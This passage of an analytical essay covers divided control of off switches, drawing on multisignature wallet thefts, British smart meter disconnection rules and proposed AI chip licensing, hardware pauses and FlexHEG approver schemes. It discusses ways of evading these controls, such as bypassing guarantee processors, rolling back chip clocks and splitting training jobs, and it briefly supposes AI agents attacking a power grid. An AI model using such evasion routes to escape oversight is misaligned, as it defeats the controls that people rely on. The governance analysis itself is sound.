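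Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine validators. Ronin's post-mortem, *Back to Building*, says that an attacker deceived one employee, got into the company's systems and gained access to all four. The fifth signature came from Axie DAO, a separate organisation. In November 2021, when the network was overloaded, Axie DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. Three months later the attacker used it to get Axie DAO's signature from inside Sky Mavis's systems. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, which works for North Korea.

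So although the rule seemed to require at least two organisations, an attacker had to break into only one. None of the nine validators raised an alarm, and Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later, when a user complained that he couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether.

Sky Mavis blamed the small number of validators and planned to have more than a hundred eventually, which would help only if others ran them. It also immediately raised the threshold from five signatures to eight, according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the first public notice of the theft. An 8-of-9 rule would have stopped this thief, who had five signatures, but it cut the number of validators needed to block a withdrawal from five to two. Sky Mavis had originally chosen a threshold of five because some validators kept falling behind the rest of the network. Under the new rule, two slow validators, or any company that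 ran two, could hold up every withdrawal. Sky Mavis announced the change as its own action, which suggests that it had a good deal of power over the rule as well as the keys.

Forgotten or carelessly granted permissions are still a problem. On November 16, 2026, someone took $6.45 million from a multisignature wallet made with Gnosis Safe software. CoinGape's *Gnosis Safe Wallet Drained of $6.45M in Suspected Hack* (2026) reports an analyst's view that the attacker misused an add-on that lets owners authorize a single key to make payments. If so, the payment never had to meet the wallet's threshold.

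Divided control, then, first requires key holders who are independent in fact. A designer can test this by counting the separate organisations that an attacker would have to break into, or a government would have to pressure, to collect k signatures. If three national agencies each held a key to an AI off switch but hired the same contractor to run their signing machines, the count would be one.

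### Signing something other than what the screen shows

On February 21, 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit after the authorized signers had signed with their own keys. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

1. The attackers deceived a developer at Safe, the supplier of Bybit's wallet software, and took over the developer's computer.
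2. They used it to alter the web page on which Bybit's signers reviewed transactions. According to NCC Group's *In-depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*, the page worked normally except when Bybit was about to make a transaction.
3. The signers saw what looked like a routine internal transfer.
4. Their signing devices, which keep private keys off the computer, received a different transaction. It pointed the wallet at a new set of rules that the attackers had written.
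5. The signers approved it, and the attackers emptied the wallet.

The signers' separate devices did not catch the false transfer, even though the attackers had altered the web page and not the devices. Changpeng Zhao, the former head of the rival exchange Binance, asked how the attackers had got past several signers' devices, in remarks quoted in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*. Part of the answer is "blind signing", in which a device asks its owner to approve data that the owner can't read. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) adds that every signer used the same compromised page. Raising Bybit's signature threshold would therefore have helped little, because any extra signers would have seen the same false transfer.

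An attack on another company, Radiant Capital, had served as a warning a few months earlier. The attackers infected several developers' computers and showed the developers harmless transactions while sending malicious ones to their devices. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that neither reading the screen carefully nor simulating the transaction in advance revealed the trick.

The theft from Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, relied on approvals that did not expire. Drift lost about $285 million on April 1, 2026, and later attributed the attack to a North Korean group, according to Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026). Any two of the five members of its Security Council could transfer administrative control of the platform. The security firm BlockSec found that the attacker got two members to sign harmful transactions in advance, through phishing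 or misleading requests. An ordinary Solana transaction expires after about ninety seconds, but these used a feature that removes the expiry. The attacker waited for a convenient moment, used the signatures to take control, loosened the withdrawal limits, and drained the platform.

Blockaid's *$285M Gone* points out that Drift's transfer of control also took effect with no waiting period. (Blockaid sells a product that it says could have protected Drift.) Under a 2-of-5 rule, it takes four members to block a transfer, so the other three could not have prevented this one by withholding their signatures. A one-day delay would have given them time to notice it, much as the timer on a lone Minuteman launch vote gives other crews time, but they would also have needed the power to cancel it.

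Key-holders must therefore be able to verify what they approve. For an AI halt, each government would need equipment it trusts to show which systems an order covers and how long the halt will last. An order should also expire soon after a holder signs it. Otherwise, if officials sign an emergency halt in January to save time later, whoever has the file in June could use it without asking them again. Even with these safeguards, a holder can understand an order and still be wrong about the reason for it. If every government relied on one laboratory's report that a model had escaped, a false report could lead them all to sign.

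### Code that everyone depends on

The Parity freeze of November 2017 locked ether in multisignature wallets, though nobody stole it. The wallets, supplied by the software company Parity, all depended on one shared program on Ethereum, which Parity had left without an owner. A user called devops199 became its owner and then destroyed it, apparently thinking it was an ordinary wallet. Parity's post-mortem, quoted by Sophos, lists 587 blocked wallets containing 513,774 ether. Early estimates of the value ranged from $150 million to $280 million, according to Fortune (2017).

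The owners still had their keys, but even if all of them had signed, no money would have moved, because the program that acted on their signatures was gone. Proskauer's *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted* recounts that a programmer had pointed out the flaw in August. Parity had treated the advice as a suggested improvement and left it for a later update.

Recovering the money would have required changing Ethereum itself. In December Parity proposed letting the creator of a destroyed program put a new one in its place. Hacking Distributed's *Ether Resurrection* (2017) examines the security risk that the creator could choose different code. Someone who had relied on a program because nobody could alter it would then have to trust its creator again.

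A fault of this kind on AI chips would have the same effect as losing every key. Chips under halt by lapse would all stop, and nobody could stop chips under halt by command.

The software that Liquid's signers used to decide what to approve failed on September 6, 2026. People on Liquid trade tokens called L-BTC, each meant to be backed by one bitcoin. To withdraw, a user destroys some tokens, and 11 of the 15 signers release the same amount of bitcoin. An attacker created about 4,000 unbacked tokens and exchanged them for about as many bitcoin, worth some $320 million. According to TRM Labs, the attacker received the bitcoin 36 minutes after creating the tokens.

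Liquid hides the amounts in its transactions, so its software, Elements, has to check that they add up without seeing them. That check alone would let someone with 10 tokens split them into 4,010 and −4,000, which still add up to 10, and then abandon the negative part. A second check, called a range proof, is supposed to rule out negative amounts. It is slow, so Elements stored the results for reuse. A bug in how it stored them let the attacker get around the check.

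The signers' machines then worked as intended. They confirmed that the withdrawal destroyed enough L-BTC and that the bitcoin was going to an approved address, but the L-BTC tokens were worthless. No one had stolen a key. In *Liquid hack*, the computer scientist Neha Narula (2026) wrote that even 100,000 signers would not have made a meaningful difference.

She also noted that some computers on the network were running older versions of Elements without the bug, and they rejected the block containing the false tokens. Liquid required 11 of its 15 signers to approve a withdrawal, so any five could block one. If five signers had been running unaffected software and had refused the withdrawal, the theft would have failed, even if none of them suspected an attack.

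The number of software suppliers a group of signers needs depends on its approval threshold. If k of n signers must approve an action, one bug from a supplier that serves k or more signers can cause a wrongful approval. A bug from a supplier that serves more than n − k signers can block every action, because fewer than k signers remain. Under an 11-of-15 rule, no supplier should therefore serve more than four signers.

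| How 15 signers divide among suppliers | One supplier's software wrongly approves | One supplier's software wrongly refuses |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 use one supplier | The act goes ahead with 15 signatures | Nothing can go ahead |
| 10 use one and 5 use another | The act fails with at most 10 signatures | Nothing can go ahead, since at most 10 can sign |
| 4, 4, 4 and 3 use four suppliers | The act fails with at most 4 signatures | Acts can still go ahead, since at least 11 can sign |

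By the same reasoning, a 2-of-3 off switch needs a different supplier for each holder, so Washington, Beijing and Brussels should each write their own signing software. The devices that generate the keys would also have to come from different suppliers. In July 2026 the technical newsletter Bitcoin Optech (2026) told people who had generated wallets on one model of the COLDCARD signing device to move their money because it was at risk of theft. Five directors who had all generated their keys on that model could have had five weak keys, whatever other software they used.

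The drawback of variety is that programs meant to follow the same rules can disagree by accident. Liquid's network split when some computers accepted the bad block and others rejected it. That disagreement was a useful warning, but another could interrupt a valid payment. Variety among signers would also not have helped Parity's customers, because the program they shared was the lock that the signers' keys opened. Each AI chip would also have a single lock, so protecting it would require careful inspection, or several chipmakers with separately designed locks.

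SideSwap, the company that handled the Liquid withdrawal, later conceded that it should have checked the size, speed and origin of withdrawals. Such checks can reduce the damage when every signer is wrong. The attacker returned about 3,400 bitcoin the next day but kept the rest. Blockstream, the company that largely maintains Elements, refused to pay a ransom and eventually made up the shortfall itself. The Block's *Liquid Network restores full bitcoin backing following $320 million exploit* (2026) reports that the tokens were fully backed again by November 3 and that Liquid was preparing to change its governance.

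### The wallets that nobody writes about

These disasters are a handful picked from a vast number of uneventful payments. Liquid had been running since 2018, according to DeFi Prime's *Liquid Network*, and smooth withdrawals are not news. To calculate a failure rate, one would need to know how many wallets exist, how long people have used them and how many have failed. Reports of thefts supply only part of the last number. Many cases in which owners are locked out of their own funds probably go unreported, since a small company that loses two of its three keys has little reason to tell anyone.

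The size of the losses also can't settle whether dividing control is safer than leaving it undivided, because systems without a multisignature rule fail too. Resolv, which Four Pillars says had no multisignature protection, collapsed ten days before the trading platform did in April. In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, more than four times the Bybit loss. According to *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026), Binance's own systems signed every transaction the attacker wrote. Exchanges let systems like these send payments without a person's approval so that customers can withdraw quickly. The theft is therefore poor evidence about what happens when several people must agree.

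The incidents are much better evidence of how divided control can fail than of how often it does. They can also show divided control working for a while. At Ronin, four stolen keys were not enough, and the thief also needed a permission that Axie DAO should have revoked in December. If Axie DAO had revoked it, the attack would probably have failed, and few people outside Sky Mavis would have heard of it.

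## Two ways to divide an off switch: electricity meters and AI chips

When too few people sign, a multisignature wallet keeps its money, but the designers of an off switch have to decide whether the system keeps running or stops. A British electricity meter keeps the power on until it receives an authorised command to cut it (halt by command). Several researchers have proposed AI chips that would stop unless they kept receiving permission to run (halt by lapse).

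### The threat to the meters

Smart meters send readings to the energy company and receive instructions from it, including one to disconnect the home. In *Who Controls the Off Switch?* (2010), Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria warned that the United States and Europe were about to install hundreds of millions of these switches with no agreed way of protecting them. Energy companies mainly wanted the switch for customers who stopped paying. A smart meter let them move such a customer to prepayment by sending a message, whereas before this could take a court order and a home visit, sometimes with a risk of violence.

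In their nightmare scenario, an attacker takes over the central computer and orders every meter to cut the supply and replace its cryptographic keys with ones the company does not know. The company can then no longer send a valid order to restore the power. Tens of millions of homes lose electricity. Electricians and desperate householders wire around the meters by hand, some people die of cold or electrocution, and replacing the meters takes years. The attacker could be a hostile state, a terrorist group, an environmental activist, a criminal who wants a ransom or a former employee with a grudge.

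A government could also misuse the switch without breaking into the system. Britain planned to route all commands through a central hub, and Anderson and Fuloria noted that the government could in theory use it to black out families who missed an energy-saving target. They saw no immediate threat of this but expected the possibility to make people uneasy, and in Pettit's view the possibility alone would justify that unease.

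### Sharing the power to switch back on

Anderson and Fuloria borrowed the idea of shared control from nuclear command, but applied it to restoring the electricity supply after an attack. They did not propose that several parties sign each disconnection.

Suppose an attacker has stolen the signing key of a supplier with four million customers. If every meter also held the public keys of Britain's other five large suppliers, the customers could sign up with one of those, which would use a signed message to take over the meter and turn the power back on. Losing many of its customers would also punish the careless company. But anyone who stole any one of the six keys could take over every meter in the country. A 1-of-6 threshold is worse than a single key, because the attacker can pick the least careful holder. So the paper suggests that a takeover should need two companies, or one company and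 the regulator.

The regulator could keep its key in equipment that normally allowed only a few thousand takeovers a day. That would slow an attacker, but it would slow a rescue just as much. At 4,000 a day, moving four million customers to new suppliers would take 1,000 days. Presumably the regulator could raise the limit in an emergency, but an attacker would then try to fool whoever had the authority to raise it.

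Adding a new supplier was another problem. Any three existing companies could admit one by signing its key, but Anderson and Fuloria expected them to delay because they had no commercial reason to help a competitor. Governments holding the keys to an AI off switch might be equally slow to admit a rival.

In their own starting proposal, each meter manufacturer would build two keys into its meters, one for normal use and one as a backup. The backup might stay in a bank vault, and the regulator would have to ask a court for it.

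Some of their other remedies did not add key-holders. Requiring fourteen days' notice before a move to prepayment would expose an attack through that route before it took effect. A button on the meter could give customers who had run out of credit about 20 more kilowatt-hours. During a shortage, they thought companies should raise the price for two hours, say from 15p to 150p per kilowatt-hour, instead of disconnecting customers. They rejected the simplest remedy, an emergency "on" switch in every home, because people could use it to avoid paying.

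### What a disconnection takes in Britain

Britain went ahead with a central hub, which the Data Communications Company (DCC) runs under a government licence. A report quoted by Computer Weekly warned that connecting all 28 million households to one organisation would present "a major vector for cyber-attacks". The government brought in GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, to help design the security. The design included several layers of protection against disconnecting all the meters at once, according to ITPro's *Government's smart meter project could be a security risk*. In an article quoted in Techdirt's *UK Government Says Smart Meters Can Definitely Be Trusted*, GCHQ later wrote that no system is completely secure but that this one struck the best balance.

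The metering rules impose extra checks on "critical" commands. For the older generation of meters, Smart DCC's *SEC Appendix AM* defines these as instructions that could affect the supply of energy or the security of a device, and disconnection would almost certainly count on newer meters too. Smart Energy Code Company's *Service Request Processing Document* sets out how a critical command reaches one of the newer meters:

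1. The energy supplier sends the DCC a signed request. The DCC checks the signature and confirms that the supplier may make requests of this kind.
2. The DCC translates the request into the meter's format and sends it back.
3. The supplier checks that the translation matches what it asked for, and signs it.
4. The DCC checks the signed version and counts it against limits on the number of such commands.
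5. If the command is within the limits, the DCC adds an authentication code of its own and sends it to the meter.

A disconnection therefore takes two organisations, because it needs both the supplier's signature and a DCC code. Neither a thief with only the supplier's signing key nor a rogue employee at the DCC could do it alone. Step 3 also addresses the weakness exploited in the Bybit theft, where signers approved something they could not read, although an attacker in full control of the supplier's computers could presumably fake the comparison too.

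But the DCC has almost no discretion, much like a missile officer with an authenticated order. If a request passes the checks, the rules require the DCC to send the command, and none of the checks covers whether the household owes money.

The limits on volume give the DCC a little more power. Smart Energy Code Company's *Threshold Anomaly Detection Procedures* set no national maximum. Each supplier sets its own limit for each type of command. For critical commands the default is zero a day, so a supplier has to file a signed limit before it can disconnect any home. If that limit differs from the DCC's guidance, the DCC telephones a senior officer at the supplier, who can insist on keeping it.

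Suppose a supplier has set a limit of 500 disconnections a day, and attackers inside its systems order a million. The first 500 homes lose power and the DCC quarantines the other 999,500 commands. The supplier can then order the release of those commands with another signed file, which the DCC must act on within 24 hours. The limit therefore gives the supplier time to notice an attack, but doesn't stop a supplier that wants to disconnect a million homes.

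The DCC also sets its own limits. If a supplier exceeds one, the DCC investigates and can insist on deleting the commands, which gives it a veto over mass disconnection. According to Smart Energy Code Company's *Threshold Anomaly Detection*, some of these limits apply to all suppliers together, so they could catch an attacker who had broken into several suppliers and stayed just under the limit at each. Smart DCC's *Definitions and Interpretation* also allows the DCC to cap a value inside a message. That might stop an attack that worried Anderson and Fuloria, in which the attacker raises the tariff so high that a prepayment customer's credit runs out almost at once.

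If nobody decides what to do with a quarantined command within 120 hours, the DCC archives it and deletes it 30 days later. A supplier that fails to answer therefore leaves its customers connected.

A change of supplier gets an additional check. Under the Smart Energy Code Company's rules, the new supplier's request goes through the DCC to a "CoS Party" (short for change of supplier), which repeats the checks, applies its own volume limit and signs the command that replaces the keys in the meter. This is close to the joint takeover that Anderson and Fuloria suggested. The old supplier does not have to agree, which matters if attackers have got into its systems. The protection this adds depends on how separate the CoS Party's staff and computers are from the DCC's.

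Faulty or malicious software could get around all these approvals. Nick Hunn, a wireless technology consultant, told ITPro that a programmer at a metering company could write code to switch off every meter on a chosen date a year later. Suppliers must confirm that new software carries its maker's signature and is on an approved list. These checks keep an outsider from substituting different software, but the approved list could include a program with a hidden shut-off date. The meters would then switch off without a command passing through the DCC, so it would have nothing to count or quarantine.

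### Chips that stop without a licence

If the DCC's computers failed, nobody could disconnect a home through them, so homes would keep their power. A similar failure at an authority that licensed AI chips would eventually switch off all the chips.

Petrie has proposed two ways of building such chips. His 2024 design put the licence check in firmware, so that a manufacturer could add it to some existing chips with an update. Someone with good equipment might defeat it by tampering with the hardware, though tampering with thousands of chips would be expensive. His 2025 design, the embedded off switch, would instead put thousands of small security circuits on each new chip, so that an attacker who disabled a few would gain very little. These circuits control the running allowance described earlier. Each licence has to include a fresh random number generated by the chip, so nobody can reuse an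 old licence or copy one chip's licence to another.

Because each licence is for a particular chip, whoever signs licences can also choose which chips go without one. If Nvidia held the signing key, its customers everywhere would depend on Nvidia and on any government that could give Nvidia orders. If the US Commerce Department had held the key in June 2026, it could have stopped Fable 5 without Anthropic's cooperation by letting the licences on the relevant chips run out, although this would also have stopped any other models on those chips. Petrie's circuits could check three governments' signatures as easily as one company's, so the choice of key-holders is a political decision.

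### Votes and vetoes on training runs

Sastry, Heim and colleagues suggested dividing control over individual jobs, with several parties using digital "votes" and "vetoes" to decide which large training runs go ahead. Suppose a company wants to train a model on 50,000 chips and five governments hold keys. The chips would begin a job of that size only after receiving enough signatures. With a simple 3-of-5 vote, any three governments could approve or block the run. If the United States and China also had vetoes, the run would need both of them and one other government, and either could stop it alone.

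Deciding run by run is far more precise than stopping chips wholesale. The governments could refuse a run that looked dangerous and still allow a weather model. But they could also approve their friends' projects and refuse their rivals'. To judge a run fairly, they would need to know a lot about it, and a company might not want to describe its next model to five governments, some of which have competing companies at home. Sastry and colleagues warned that careless controls on computing could damage privacy and the economy and concentrate power. Their proposal for votes and vetoes could do any of these, depending on who held the keys.

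A vote on starting a run also comes too late for models that have already finished training. Unless the chips could recognise a large job, a developer could divide it into smaller ones that needed no vote. FlexHEG, a proposed tamper-resistant processor beside or inside the AI chip, would check rules like this.

### Three signatures a week

Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, proposed a much cruder measure, a pause enforced by hardware. His essay defends "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", by which he means speeding up technologies that protect people without giving more power to central authorities. Critics in AI safety had told him that there might not be time for this, because human-level AI could be three years away and superintelligence another three. He preferred legal liability for those who use, offer or develop AI, and would turn to the pause only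 if he became convinced that liability was too weak.

The pause would cut the world's available computing power by about 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. New AI hardware of the kind used in data centres would contain a trusted chip and would keep running only if the chip received signatures from three major international bodies every week. At least one body would have no military affiliation, but Buterin did not name any of them. Laptops and other consumer devices would be exempt. He thought this would spare everyone "spy chips or kill switches" at home, and that the nuisance of getting a signature every week would discourage governments from extending the scheme.

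He chose hardware because he thought rules based on the cost of training were already going out of date. DeepSeek had trained a strong model for only $6 million, and costs were shifting from training to inference in newer systems such as OpenAI's o1. A missing signature would stop both training and inference on the same chip.

All three bodies must sign each week, so, as under any unanimous lapse rule, any one of them can stop every chip in the scheme by not signing. This holds whether it is worried about AI, short of staff or recovering from a cyberattack, and it can keep the chips off for as long as it likes. Buterin intends the pause to last one or two years, but nothing in the mechanism ends it.

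A weekly schedule also gives three organisations 156 chances a year to miss a deadline. If each accidentally missed one week in a thousand (an invented rate), independently of the others, the chance of at least one unplanned worldwide stoppage in a year would be about 14%. Under a 2-of-3 rule, it would be about one in 6,400. Signing several weeks ahead would reduce the risk but make a deliberate halt slower, as with Petrie's longer licences.

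A body that can stop everything by withholding its signature could do so for reasons other than worry about AI. It could ask for money, a policy change or a seat for an ally in return for its next signature, and ask again the following week. This matters even to someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely, and who might accept occasional accidental stoppages so that one worried body could stop everything.

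### What all-or-nothing prevents

Buterin's main protection against this sort of abuse is that any signature that kept one chip running would work on all of them. The three bodies therefore could not renew American licences and let Chinese ones lapse, as the holder of Petrie's signing key could. They also could not easily exempt a military that had bought the same chips. Buterin considered such exemptions a serious risk with pauses that rely on legal orders.

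The bodies might try to get around this by giving the week's signatures privately to a favoured country, but if a single copy leaked, anyone could use it. For extra safety, Buterin suggested that a chip could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures were on a public blockchain. The favoured country then could not run its chips until everyone else could get the signatures too.

As a result, a signatory can't threaten one country alone, since carrying out the threat would also stop data centres in countries friendly to the signatory. But a country with few AI data centres would lose little in a worldwide halt, so a body under its influence could make the threat more credibly than one that answered to the United States or China.

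The rule also applies only to chips that contain the lock. A government that could order unlocked chips from a factory would be exempt from the start. Buterin expected random inspections to catch this, and they might, if inspectors could get into military data centres. Chips made before the scheme began are another gap. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year, every new chip has the lock and nobody scraps an old one. Unlocked chips would still make up half of the total after one year and an eighth after three. The scheme would have to run for about 3.3 years before a halt could cut computing power by 90%, and about 6.6 years before it could cut it by 99%. Buterin was planning for a world where dangerous AI might be five years away, so manufacturers would have to start adding locks almost at once.

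Using the same signature on every chip creates a technical problem that Petrie's design avoids. A shared signature can't be a reply to one chip's random number, so each chip needs a clock to check that the signature is for the current week. An owner who could turn the clock back might run the chip indefinitely on last month's signatures. Buterin did not explain how the chip would keep reliable time.

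Perhaps the most serious drawback is that the three bodies could not shut down one company's AI alone. If its agents were attacking a power grid, the bodies would also have to stop everybody else's industrial AI, including systems that hospitals and other power grids relied on. They would probably hesitate, and a threat confined to one company might never seem bad enough to justify a shutdown. A pause would also take computing power away from safety researchers and people building the defences that Buterin wanted the extra time for. Exempting them would require signatures that distinguished between users, which the bodies could also use to punish an enemy.

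Buterin acknowledged that both liability and the hardware pause "have holes in them". He called them temporary stopgaps, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop about five years later. He also warned in the essay that with centralised control, "the center is often itself the source of risk", and any of his three signatories could be a source of risk too.

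## AI chip rules signed by a group of states

Buterin's three bodies could only stop all the chips in the scheme at once. If chips could detect what they were computing, a group of states could ban certain training runs without affecting the chips used by hospitals and weather forecasters. Three reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned in 2025, contain the fullest plan for this. James Petrie, who also designed the embedded off switch, is an author of all three.

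Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that rival states might accept limits on AI if each could check that the others were complying, but that none wants foreign inspectors studying its best models. An inspector that every state trusted could look at everything and report only whether a state had complied. Petrie and colleagues think such an inspector would be extremely hard to find, so they propose building one into the chip.

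### A second processor beside the AI chip

Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a smaller computer, the *guarantee processor*. In the strongest version, all data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, so it can record what the chip does, encrypt the results so that only approved chips can read them, and block anything that breaks the rules.

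A rule might limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A single chip can count its own operations, but a big training run uses many thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes that each guarantee processor attach a log to the data it sends, listing how many operations each chip has contributed. If chip A does 2,000 operations and passes the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and passes it back, adding A's total of 2,000 to B's total of 3,000 would give 5,000. The log shows that B's total already includes A's 2,000, so the true figure is 3,000. The processors would stop a run once it reached the limit.

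A developer could try to get around the limit by loading a half-trained model as if it were ordinary outside data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could vouch for such data, or the developer could be required to wait months before using it. Some rules are much harder to automate. For example, a chip can't detect whether a user searching a program for security flaws means to fix them or exploit them.

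All of this fails if someone can open the case and bypass the guarantee processor. One proposed enclosure has a fine conducting mesh in its walls. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical resistance, which sensors detect, running on a battery when the power is off. The device then erases its secret keys and can also ruin the AI chip, for example by applying a high voltage to thousands of tiny one-way switches inside it. The enclosure must also let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip without leaving a hole for an attacker's tools. Petrie and Aarne concede that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though they can't say what it would cost per chip, so inspectors would still have to visit the data centres.

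### How the chip checks an update

The rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware, so whoever can update the firmware can change them. The reports deal with this by requiring several signatures on each update:

1. The processor computes a short fingerprint of the new firmware.
2. It goes through the signatures that came with the update, skipping any signer who is not on its list and any it has already counted.
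3. It checks each remaining signature against that signer's public key and the fingerprint.
4. It accepts the update once it has counted k valid signatures.

Skipping repeated signers prevents one government from signing three times, unless it controls three of the keys.

An update can also change the list of signers and the number of signatures required (k), so under a 4-of-5 rule four states could remove the fifth. If all five must sign, no state can be removed without its consent, which is one argument for requiring unanimity.

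### Every approver signs a change

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) use the term *approver* for a key-holder whose signature is required for every rule change. Their basic arrangement has a small set of approvers, all major states or blocs. Smaller states could form a bloc and act as one approver.

Each approver can veto any change. Aarne and Petrie want this because it makes it hard for one group of states to write rules that serve its own politics. They point out that it also means new restrictions have to wait for the approver who is least worried about AI. But the most worried approver can also block attempts to relax the rules. If the limit on a training run were 10²⁶ operations, and Beijing wanted to cut it to a tenth of that while Washington wanted to raise it tenfold, each would veto the other's change and the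 limit would stay where it is. Whoever negotiates the first set of rules therefore has a lot of influence over all the later ones.

### Expiry and extension

If updates were voluntary, an owner who preferred the old rules could decline the new ones. So each update expires, after three months for example, and a chip without a newer one locks down. This makes the scheme a halt by lapse. If the approvers can't agree on the next update, every chip stops when the current one expires, and any one approver could threaten to cause this by withholding approval.

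Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller fraction of the approvers extend the current rules unchanged. If the three approvers are the United States, China and the European Union, that fraction determines who can shut everything down.

| Signatures needed to extend the current rules | Who can keep the chips running under those rules | Who can make all the chips lock down |
|---|---|---|
| No extensions allowed | Nobody, once the update expires | Any one approver |
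| 2 of 3 | Any two | Any two, by refusing to extend |
| 1 of 3 | Any one | Only all three together |

This gives the states two ways to halt AI, with different thresholds. All three can sign new rules that forbid nearly everything or, in the middle row, two can refuse to extend the old ones. Unless chips also need short-lived licences, neither way is fast, because a chip can run under the old rules until its update expires. Petrie and Aarne describe licences that specify the oldest firmware version a chip may use, so owners would have to install the new rules when their current licence ran out.

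The 1-of-3 rule allows one approver to cheat, although it looks safest for the users. All three approvers might respond to an alarming discovery by signing an update with a stricter limit. One of them could then secretly sign an extension of the old rules and use it in a few of its own data centres, where the chips could not detect that newer rules existed.

Aarne and Petrie offer three remedies. Requiring more signatures for an extension would make secret cheating harder, but it would also make a lockdown easier to trigger. Chips could also prove to outsiders which version they are running, though a state could claim that some of its chips were lost in transit. Each approver could also keep its signing key inside a FlexHEG device that would not sign two conflicting updates. They leave the details of that idea to future research, and it would work only if the device were secure.

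### Voting by supermajority

The main alternative is to give states votes and require k of n votes to change the rules. Some states could have more votes than others, and Aarne and Petrie say that even a large multinational company might be able to negotiate a vote. No single state could then block a restriction that nearly everyone else thought urgent. But a winning coalition could also slow down a type of chip that mainly one country uses, or force a leading country to share its technology.

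A major state would therefore want enough votes to block a change by itself. Aarne and Petrie put this number at n − k, which is one too few. If a change needs 67 of 100 votes (k = 67, n = 100), a state with 33 votes can't stop the other 67 from passing it. The state needs 34, which is n − k + 1.

The extra vote can decide how many states get a veto. At a threshold of 67, a veto takes 34 votes. At most two states could have one, because three vetoes would take 102 votes. Raising the threshold to 68 lowers the number needed for a veto to 33, so three states could each have one. Together they would hold 99 votes, leaving one for the rest of the world. A voting system that gave three great powers vetoes would then look almost exactly like a system with three approvers.

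### The case for accepting a veto

Aarne and Petrie also consider leaving out extensions and letting any approver stop the industry. Advanced AI could affect everyone and might threaten human survival, so perhaps nobody should develop it unless all the major parties consent. Someone who accepts this argument for a new and dangerous kind of model may still not want one government to be able to turn off a hospital's software.

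The proposed solution is to separate research chips from chips that run finished models and apply the veto only to the research chips. If Brussels refused to sign, laboratories in all three places would have to stop developing new models, but hospitals could keep using the ones they had. This improves on Buterin's scheme, but the veto could not stop a finished model that turns out to be dangerous. It also requires consent only from the approvers, who may not include most of the countries affected.

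### The baseline ruleset and ratchets

When their update or licence expires, chips could also fall back on a *baseline ruleset*, a permanent list of things they may do. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights. The ruleset could allow any computation on a cluster that is too small to be dangerous and has only a slow connection to the outside. It could also allow particular programs, including AI models, that an authority had once signed as safe.

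A baseline makes a veto less harmful, because an approver who withheld a signature would restrict the chips without turning them off. It might also make extensions unnecessary. But nobody can force owners to correct a permanent rule. If a model on the permanent list turned out a year later to help people make biological weapons, the states could not stop its use by letting the chips' licences lapse. According to Petrie and Aarne, a baseline would leave little to govern if it were too generous and would hardly protect users if it were too strict. Large states would probably still object to a system that could keep them out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

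A next step would be to limit what future updates can do. In Dalrymple's original version of FlexHEG, for instance, no later update could make chips report on their owners. Petrie and colleagues think such limits are probably not feasible in early versions, because someone would have to define "reporting", "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely enough for a program to recognise them, and get the definitions right the first time.

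A *ratchet* is a limit of the same kind that is easier to program. Rules can only become looser, because the chips never force an update and owners install only the updates that let them do more. Each owner can therefore veto new restrictions on their own chips, while the approvers can still refuse to loosen the rules. For this to be safe, the first rules have to be very strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine states agreeing to such rules after a major AI accident, banning all computing jobs above a moderate size and then adding exceptions one by one. If researchers later learned to do dangerous things with smaller jobs, the states would have no way to tighten the limit.

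### A licence that any one state can grant

The rules apply to every chip alike, but a government may also want to stop one user for reasons the chips can't detect, such as suspicion that a company is helping terrorists. For such cases, the reports describe operating licences that chips must renew. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so that users wouldn't all depend on a single government.

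If Washington, Beijing and Brussels could each grant licences, all three would have to refuse before a user's chips stopped. A laboratory that Washington had cut off for criticising the president could ask Brussels instead. (Washington could still give a laboratory on its own territory a legal order to stop, as Commerce did with Anthropic, and the chips would be no help.)

Such a licence protects users from a hostile government much better than it protects the world from a dangerous user, because a company would need only one friendly government to sign. The rule would also prevent one of the uses that Aarne and Petrie have in mind for licences. If a state says that 5,000 of its chips have gone missing, its rivals will suspect that it has moved them to a secret data centre. Refusing to license those chips would reassure everyone, but under this rule the state that reported them missing could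 license them itself. It would be difficult to show that the state had not done so, because signatures can prove that a state issued a licence but not that it never issued one.

### A signatory that has escaped the rules

The worst failure in these designs begins when one approver secretly finds a way to free its own chips from the controls. Opening enclosures by hand would be slow, but Aarne and Petrie think a software flaw might free a huge number of chips quickly. The state that found the flaw would remain an approver, so the others would still need its signature.

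If the design has no extensions, that state can refuse to sign the next update, and every other state's chips will lock down within about three months while its own keep running. If any two of the three approvers can extend the rules, the other two can keep their chips on, but they can't relax the existing limits to catch up, because that takes all three signatures. A state that discovered cheating under an ordinary treaty could stop complying, but here the other states would have to break into their own chips or manufacture new ones, and the cheating state might be far ahead by then.

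This problem arises because all three approvers must agree to any change, a requirement that also protects them from each other. If any two could change the rules, they could release their own chips as soon as they discovered the escape, but they could also impose rules on the third when it had done nothing wrong. Adding approvers helps because, under a 4-of-5 rule, an escaped state could not hold the other four to the old limits, and imposing a rule on one state would take all four others. But the United States and China would each have to accept that the other four could outvote it, which neither seems likely to do.

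### Would a state want to cheat?

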